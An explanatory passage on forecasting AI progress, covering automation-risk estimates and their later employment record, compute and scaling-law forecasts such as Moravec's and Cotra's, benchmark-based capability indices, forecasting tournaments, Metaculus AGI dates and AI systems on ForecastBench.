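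Suppose a group of 100 workers contains 50 in an occupation rated 0.95 and 50 in one rated 0.05. Counting by occupation puts 50 of them at high risk. If the survey data don't distinguish the two occupations, a regression may give all 100 workers a probability of 0.5, so nobody is counted as high risk. The average probability is 0.5 in both cases.

Coelli and Borland attribute the gap between 47% and 9% mainly to the survey's broad groups and limited list of tasks, not to real differences between workers in the same occupation. If they are right, the 9% estimate is not simply a correction of the 47% estimate. The figures for face-to-face work are also weaker evidence than they look, because a clerk may talk to colleagues all day even if the bookkeeping doesn't require it.

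Arntz and colleagues also argue in the 2016 paper that exposure need not lead to displacement, which doesn't depend on their 9% estimate. Employers may adopt a machine slowly, and workers may move to other tasks. The paper cites an estimate that computerisation created a net 11.6 million jobs across 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010.

### Employment since 2013

Coelli and Borland compared the 2013 probabilities with the change in American employment in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others. Personal care aide was a high-risk occupation, with a probability of 0.74, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

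Occupations with higher probabilities did grow more slowly. A probability of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth over the five years, although the probabilities explained only 2.4% of the variation between occupations. Economists already had a simpler way to predict such differences, based on whether a job is routine and whether it is mental or manual. Employment in routine mental work, such as office administration, grew by about 1%, compared with 11% to 12% in the other categories. Once Coelli and Borland took these categories into account, the 2013 probabilities had no statistically significant relationship with growth.

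A 2021 OECD study by Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, used the OECD's own later risk estimates to examine 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Total employment grew in all of them. Employment in high-risk occupations also grew, but by only 6%, compared with 18% in low-risk ones.

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) examined employment from 2019 to 2024 in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They took 80 occupations with the highest or lowest "AI applicability" scores, which measure how well Microsoft's Copilot chatbot helps with an occupation's activities, and could match 70 of them to the 2013 probabilities. The table shows their reported average change in employment and the median change calculated from their occupation-level figures.

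| 2013 risk group | Occupations | Average change | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | −3.5% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | −7.5% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +0.5% |

The averages count every occupation equally, however few people work in it. Employment of fashion and other models rose by 131%, and without them the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as the moderate group's. Employment in the typical low-risk occupation hardly grew, but a 55% rise among prosthodontists (dentists who specialise in replacement teeth) increased the low-risk average a lot.

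Grouping the occupations by AI applicability gives a different result. Total employment rose by 4% in the occupations where Copilot was most useful and fell by about 1% in those where it was least useful. The period includes the pandemic and ends in 2024, when agents were still new, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effects of today's AI. It also isn't a strong test of the 47% estimate, because it covers only a tenth of the occupations and leaves out those with middling AI scores.

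### How a forecast of feasibility could fail

These employment figures alone can't refute the 2013 claim, because employers may keep people in jobs that machines could do. Falling employment doesn't prove the claim either. Telemarketers topped Frey and Osborne's list, with a 0.99 probability of automation, and their number fell by 51% between 2019 and 2024, but regulation or changing habits could also have caused that drop.

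A direct test would compare the probabilities with what machines can do at the end of the period. If the deadline is 2033 and the probabilities are well calibrated, machines should by then be able to do every task in about nine in ten of the occupations rated near 0.9 and about one in twenty of those rated near 0.05. The forecast would fail if machines still couldn't do most of the work in roofing (0.90) and waiting tables (0.94), or if many occupations rated low-risk proved automatable. But Frey and Osborne set no resolution criteria, and "perhaps a decade or two" leaves room to move the deadline.

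The reasoning behind the low ratings already looks weak, because creativity has turned out to be a much weaker barrier to automation than the paper assumed. Frey and Osborne used a subtle joke as an example of what would be hard for computers. By 2024, according to research that Broady and colleagues cite, people rated jokes by an early version of ChatGPT as at least as funny as jokes written by people. Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians a 0.047 probability of automation because their work requires creativity, yet by late 2026 AI had solved important open problems in mathematics. Software developers got 0.042, and Spotify now says that most of its developers no longer need to write their own code. These examples don't show that machines can do the whole of these jobs, so the low probabilities may still prove right.

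Progress on physical work has been less clear. Frey and Osborne mentioned that robots could not recover after dropping an object, and Broady and colleagues describe a humanoid robot, Atlas, that now can. But Frey and Osborne also said robots would need to be reliable over thousands of repetitions a day, which is much harder to show in a demonstration.

Frey and Osborne reconsidered their estimate in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), after ChatGPT appeared. They still expected automation to replace many jobs, but "not because of the latest Generative AI", in the words of the title of a comment piece they published that October. They thought companies would use generative AI only for lower-stakes work, such as customer service, for the time being. Frey said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* that the bottlenecks they identified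 in 2013 would continue to limit automation "in the absence of major breakthroughs". That condition makes the forecast hard to score, since almost any large advance since then could count as a breakthrough. Within three years, the creative bottleneck had become much less limiting, at least in programming and mathematics.

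## Forecasts from computing power and scaling laws

Some forecasters measure how much computation a dollar buys and extend that trend into the future. They then estimate how much computation an AI milestone needs and look for the date when the trend reaches that amount.

### Moravec and the brain

Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines. To estimate the speed needed to match the brain, Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap machines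 to reach that speed in the 2020s.

The forecast hardware arrived on time. In 2022 Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card that does about 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second. An operation isn't quite the same as an instruction, but this is very close for a forecast made 24 years earlier. However, the card did not bring human-level intelligence with it.

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a brain but left out the computation needed to train one. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A machine with the computing power Moravec estimated would need more than 6,000 years to perform that many.

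Moravec also underestimated how much people would spend on developing AI. Supercomputers were already approaching the required power in 1998, but in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* he dismissed tying up a $20 million machine "to develop one ersatz-human". A company can copy a trained model for millions of customers, so spending much more to develop one can be worthwhile.

The estimate for the brain was also uncertain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier figure of about 10¹² operations a second, based on a count of the brain's switching operations. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the hundredfold difference between the two estimates moves the forecast by ten years. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy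 was wrong about the computers, but progress also required more than faster hardware.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, including Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, found a way to predict how much extra training would improve a language model. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. The researchers found that loss fell as a power of compute, of the amount of data, and of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Such relationships are called scaling laws. Loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so doubling the compute cut the loss by about 3.4%.

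A DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann published a more detailed version in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its data became, because text is never fully predictable. Training takes about 6ND operations.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ operations. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the compute rises a hundredfold and the loss falls to 1.81, which halves the reducible part above 1.69. The probability that the model typically assigns to the right token rises from about 14% to 16%.

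The 2020 scaling law implied that companies should use most of their extra compute to train bigger models, while the 2022 law implied dividing it about equally between model size and data. Many of the largest models built between the two were trained on too little data for their size. Both laws describe a particular way of training, and a better method can produce better results than the laws predict.

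### Why loss doesn't predict abilities

A two-point rise in the probability of the right token seems small, and a forecaster can't use the formula to predict whether the larger model will be able to write a working program. Du (2024) notes that scaling laws concern loss, and that researchers had studied how scale affects particular tasks much less.

Part of the difficulty is that smooth improvement in the steps of a task can look like the sudden appearance of an ability. If a task has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% a step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall because the model has improved at something unrelated to the task.

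People who train the models have the same problem. In remarks collected in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff said that they could predict the loss, but that lower loss made models more intelligent in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed loss as a common measure of progress and published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics at about 0.76. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, so these figures can't be compared with Chinchilla's. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would come at which loss. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI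 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and points out how little the loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

The models got much better in those three years, mostly because of what came after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI used it to make "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecast based only on pretraining loss would have missed almost all of that progress.

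A trend in loss over time can also break, because a scaling law relates loss to compute rather than to time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years, but it took under four. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence against the common claim that pretraining had stopped producing gains. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small.

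### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed forecast of this kind. It concerned "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, which Moravec had omitted. Since nobody knew the amount, Cotra used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight.

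| Anchor | Training would take as much compute as... | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain uses from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | the same, with tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | the same, with tasks lasting weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
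| Evolution | all animal nervous systems have used since the first neurons | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough. The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does 10²⁴ over the billion seconds (32 years) it takes to raise and educate an adult. The evolution anchor came to about 10⁴¹ operations. The three network anchors used scaling laws to estimate how much data a brain-sized model would need.

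Cotra then estimated how much compute a developer could afford in each year. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The table shows the calculation with rounded numbers and a halving time of 2.5 years for the algorithms.

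| Year | Spending on one run | Operations per dollar | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 times | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2050 | $400 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 4,000 times | about 7 × 10³⁵ |

The last column is effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the weighted anchors that falls below that year's effective compute. The forecast put this probability at 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050.

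In 2022 Cotra moved the median forecast for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040, and raised the probability of its arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. One reason was that Cotra had lowered the threshold to AI that could automate AI research, because other capabilities might follow quickly. Cotra also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and had seen models continue to improve with scale.

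Yudkowsky argued against the whole approach in 2021. He said that the compute a mind needs depends on its algorithm, and that human engineers will not use the one evolution found, so knowing how much compute the brain uses is little help in predicting when they will succeed. He also pointed out that Moravec had already tried the same method. Defenders can answer that the brain at least shows what is possible, and that Cotra's wide range allows for much ignorance. But the lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the median depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra set by judgement. In the table above, effective compute grows tenfold about every three years, so a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by nearly nine years.

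### One score from many benchmarks

To check the assumption about algorithms, someone has to measure capability over a long period, and most benchmarks don't last long enough. Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

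score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The log-odds of the score equal α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. A steep slope means the questions are all about equally hard, so scores rise quickly as capability increases.

Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken all the same tests. Suppose model A scores 95% on an easy test and 30% on a medium one, and model B scores 60% on the medium test and 10% on a hard one. The medium test links the easy and hard tests, so all three tests can go on one scale. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and a program adjusted the values of C, D and α until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The scale's zero point is arbitrary. The published ECI sets the scale so that Claude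 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Because the ECI is a single number, models with the same score can have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models are better at programming, and worse at mathematics, than their ECI implies. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Scores for older models are imprecise. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126, with an interval from 115 to 133, which spans more points than a year of recent progress adds.

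### Compute times algorithms

With a long series of capability scores, Ho and colleagues could separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute. They assumed that

C = k ln(F) + b

where F is the training compute and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used families of Meta's Llama models that differ in size but share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability was therefore falling by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

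This estimate is very uncertain. It rests on three families of four models each, and the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50 depending on the family. One family, Llama 3.1, gives a much higher rate than the others. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of this result but found no good reason to leave the family out.

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. That pace didn't last, and Epoch AI later measured growth of fourfold to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024.

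Growth in compute and gains in algorithmic efficiency multiply. Suppose that chips give 1.32 times as many operations per dollar each year, which is a doubling every 2.5 years, and that a company spends 3.4 times as much as the year before. Its compute grows 4.5-fold. If its algorithms also become six times as efficient, its effective compute grows 4.5 × 6 = 27-fold in a year. It would grow only 4.5-fold if the algorithms did not improve, and 225-fold if they became 50 times as efficient. Capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so a 27-fold increase adds 0.168 × ln(27) = 0.55 units, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, rather than making the model 27 times as capable.

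Multiplying growth in compute by gains from better algorithms may also count some gains twice. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements to algorithms do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new design saves 10% in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Part of what looks like progress in algorithms would then stop if compute stopped growing.

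These measurements make it possible to check Cotra's inputs, though not the median date itself.

| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | halves every 2.5 years | about the same |
| Largest training run of 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ operations | about 5 × 10²⁶ (xAI's Grok 4) |
| Compute needed for a given result | halves every 2 to 3 years | halves about every 5 months (Ho and colleagues) |

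Cotra's assumptions about hardware and spending held up well, but the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, for which Cotra had the least evidence, was much too slow. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold every year from 2020 and Cotra's other assumptions stay the same, effective compute reaches 7 × 10³⁵ in 2030 instead of 2050. This isn't a forecast of transformative AI in 2030, because the sixfold figure describes benchmark scores, which may improve faster than the abilities Cotra had in mind, and Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors still applies.

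### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI found that capability, as measured by the best ECI score, rose about 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. It also found that from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best score rose by 14 points a year, while models that don't reason improved by only 6.

Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on artificial data in which nothing had sped up, and it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On the real data it found a 1.95-fold speed-up, just short of the twofold threshold they had set. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and comparing how well they predicted the next six months. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and the best fit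 was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no such evidence.

The three are not fully independent, because the ECI and the mathematics index share some tests. All three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

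The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration occurred in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had a similar twofold speed-up only in late 2025. On this reading, the two companies adopted the same change of method a year apart, and forecasters shouldn't expect the pace of frontier progress to keep doubling.

Extending the old trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. The mistake was hard to avoid even later. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the faster trend began when people were saying that pretraining was hitting a wall. In early 2025 Todd expected pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software all to keep working through 2028, and so far they have. But Todd's capability forecasts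 were too low. They often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one because it wasn't clear which would continue.

### Kaplan's disclosure

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of the compute behind AI models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). He also wrote that progress in algorithms has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply in the same thread suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used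 more.

If outsiders overestimate training compute by a larger factor each year, they underestimate the contribution of algorithms. For example, if effective compute grows 27-fold a year and analysts believe training compute grows 4.5-fold, they attribute the remaining factor of six to algorithms. If training compute grows only threefold, the factor for algorithms is nine. Overestimating compute by the same factor every year wouldn't cause this error, because the factor cancels out when one year is compared with the next. Kaplan's statement covers only one company, and McCandlish thinks that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the statement doesn't establish the rate for the industry.

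Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need computers to try out new algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, doubling the number of researchers, human or AI, speeds up progress by 46%. Doubling research compute as well doubles the rate of progress.

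### Power, chips, data and money

Forecasters usually estimate each limit on training separately and take the lowest. Using this method in 2024, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible in 2030. It found that electricity was the tightest limit, followed by the supply of chips.

A site with one gigawatt of power can run about 700,000 chips if each takes 1,400 watts, including cooling. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 100 days, the run totals 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ takes 80 times as many, through some combination of more power, more efficient chips, longer runs and several sites working together. A forecast of the limit set by electricity therefore depends on forecasts of chip design and of how fast utilities can build.

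Training data runs short more slowly, because under the 2022 scaling law the optimal amount of text grows only with the square root of compute. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI has estimated the stock of public human text at roughly 300 trillion. Developers can train on the same text several times or use models to generate more, and reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers more than text. The shortage is therefore less of a barrier than it seemed when training consisted almost entirely of pretraining.

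Money may be the hardest of the four to sustain. At $2 an hour for a chip of the kind just described, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. If spending on a single run kept growing 3.4-fold a year, a run would cost more than $60 billion in five years. Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP is a guess at where investors or governments would stop.

Capability would probably keep growing even if training compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half the recent pace. That assumes researchers keep enough computers for their experiments, but a shortage of power, chips or money would limit experiments too.

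## Forecasting tournaments from 2021 and their resolved questions

A forecasting tournament rewards accuracy with money or a place in a ranking, which a survey of AI researchers does not, so participants have a reason to look things up and report what they believe. The organisers write each question so that anyone could check the answer later, such as "What will be the best published score on this benchmark on 30 June 2022?" Participants answer with probabilities and can usually revise them as news comes in. The organisers then score the answers with a rule such as the Brier score.

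Organisers also combine the answers into one forecast, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual ones. The simplest way is to take the median, which is 20% if three people give an event 5%, 20% and 30%. Organisers can also give more weight to people whose earlier forecasts were accurate. If the third person has the best record and their forecast counts three times as much as each of the others, the weighted average is 23%.

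Many organisers wanted people with a track record in geopolitical forecasting to forecast AI too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues competed in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They found that some volunteers forecast elections, wars and economies with unusual accuracy year after year, and called them superforecasters. Few superforecasters were specialists. They typically started from a base rate (how often similar things had happened before), adjusted it in small steps, and avoided being surer than the evidence allowed.

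These habits ought to work on any subject, and AI researchers may lack them. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a careers organisation's review of forecasts, points out that someone can publish papers on one kind of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. But a base rate is based on the past, so it misleads when progress speeds up.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first forecasts with the results.

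| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%. The forecasters expected a gain of about 0.7 in log-odds, but the actual gain was 2.6, nearly four times as large. They did not expect a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt found even that forecast surprisingly high.

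Almost all of the gain came from one system, Google's Minerva, and Google published its score on the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The error would only have shown up later, though, because in 2022 AI reached a level that the forecasters had expected in 2025.

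Hypermind's software limited how wide a range the forecasters could enter, which may have made them look too confident. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, thought the MATH result would very likely have exceeded the 95th percentile of his forecast even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters with a particular interest in AI, who had no limit on their ranges. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Steinhardt thought most machine learning researchers would probably have done even worse. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

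One reader suggested using the typical speed of progress on new benchmarks as a better base rate. MATH was new, and few people had tried to do well on it, so the slow progress so far was a poor guide to future progress. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. Forecasters who had considered the general rate for new benchmarks would have given a much wider range.

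Steinhardt entered forecasts for June 2023 and did well. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, was slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. These results showed that people who followed the field could predict a year of fast progress, though two questions are too few to establish who forecasts AI best.

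### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much larger comparison of specialists and generalists, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people from their own group. Next, teams of experts and teams of superforecasters merged and tried to persuade each other. Finally, everyone read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The organisers rewarded accuracy and, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

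The AI questions covered benchmark scores, training compute, the year AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the date of AGI. Google published Minerva's score on the MATH benchmark during the first stage. Superforecasters' early forecasts for the top MATH score in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, barely above Minerva's score. They raised their forecasts in the later stages, but these were still too low.

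By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
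| Gold standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave the four results probabilities two to four times as high as the other group did. The results all reflect the same few years of progress in language models, so they favour the experts by much less than the roughly 65 to one they would if they were independent.

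Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists expect more progress in their own subject, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for carbon capture.

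Cautious forecasts also did well on most questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. The benchmarks were an exception, and forecasters who had learned caution from the other questions had good reason to get them wrong.

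The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose estimates of long-range risk to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so this is a weak test of whether people who forecast AI well tend to share a particular view of its dangers. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

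### The Metaculus dates for AGI

Metaculus has the longest-running public forecast of AGI. The question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Barnett, 2020), sets four conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who try to expose it as a machine, answer questions well in many fields, solve programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car.

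80,000 Hours notes that the median forecast was about 50 years away in 2020. By February 2025, the Metaculus median was April 2030. It moved later, to October 2033, by that autumn, then earlier, to November 2030 in July 2026 and back to April 2030 in December.

Nobody can score this series until a system meets the conditions or enough time passes without one. In February 2025, the forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival by October 2026. That date has passed and the question is still open, an outcome to which they had given a 75% chance. New evidence should change a forecast, so a moving median doesn't prove error. A long run of changes in one direction is more suspicious, because anyone who could predict further falls in the median should have lowered their own forecast immediately. The drop from 50 years to five therefore suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly.

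The pool of forecasters who produce the number has also changed, growing from about 1,500 in February 2025 to 1,900 in December 2026. 80,000 Hours suspects that the question attracts people unusually interested in AI. Using the same definition, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2048, while Metaculus users in February 2026 gave it the same chance by 2029. Because the definition includes robotics, slow progress there could delay the date until long after AI can do most office work. But a system could also meet all four conditions and still be unable to carry out a long project.

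A second Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, has easier conditions. Its median forecast was once January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. In July 2026 the question was still open, and the median was September 2027. Forecasters who had been far too slow to expect language models could also expect a milestone too soon.

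### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters have also predicted when AI would match them at forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In February 2026, the median superforecaster in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

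In ForecastBench, forecasters give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The score on each market question is the forecaster's squared error minus the squared error of the market price, so forecasters aren't penalized for answering harder questions.

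Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works through the calculation. On their 57 resolved market questions, superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market, a difference of −0.0173. ForecastBench adds the market's average error on all questions, 0.0769, to get 0.0596, and converts this to a scale on which 100 is perfect:

score = 100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6

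The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, scored 76.6 in August 2026. In the July results, chance could easily explain the remaining difference in overall accuracy (p = 0.41).

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast* (Good Judgment, 2026). The human scores came from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters owe much of their accuracy to working in teams and updating. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment, which the Forecasting Research Institute agrees becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

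Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying the market prices in their prompts. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, it cited a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and those prices. Dominus calculated that a system that submitted the price it saw would score 70.9, and that one that submitted the more recent price from the day forecasts were due would score 72.3. Copying alone therefore can't explain Cassi's score of 76.6. It might explain many weaker entries, since 442 of the 527 that Dominus tested did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None of the 527 clearly beat that price once Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

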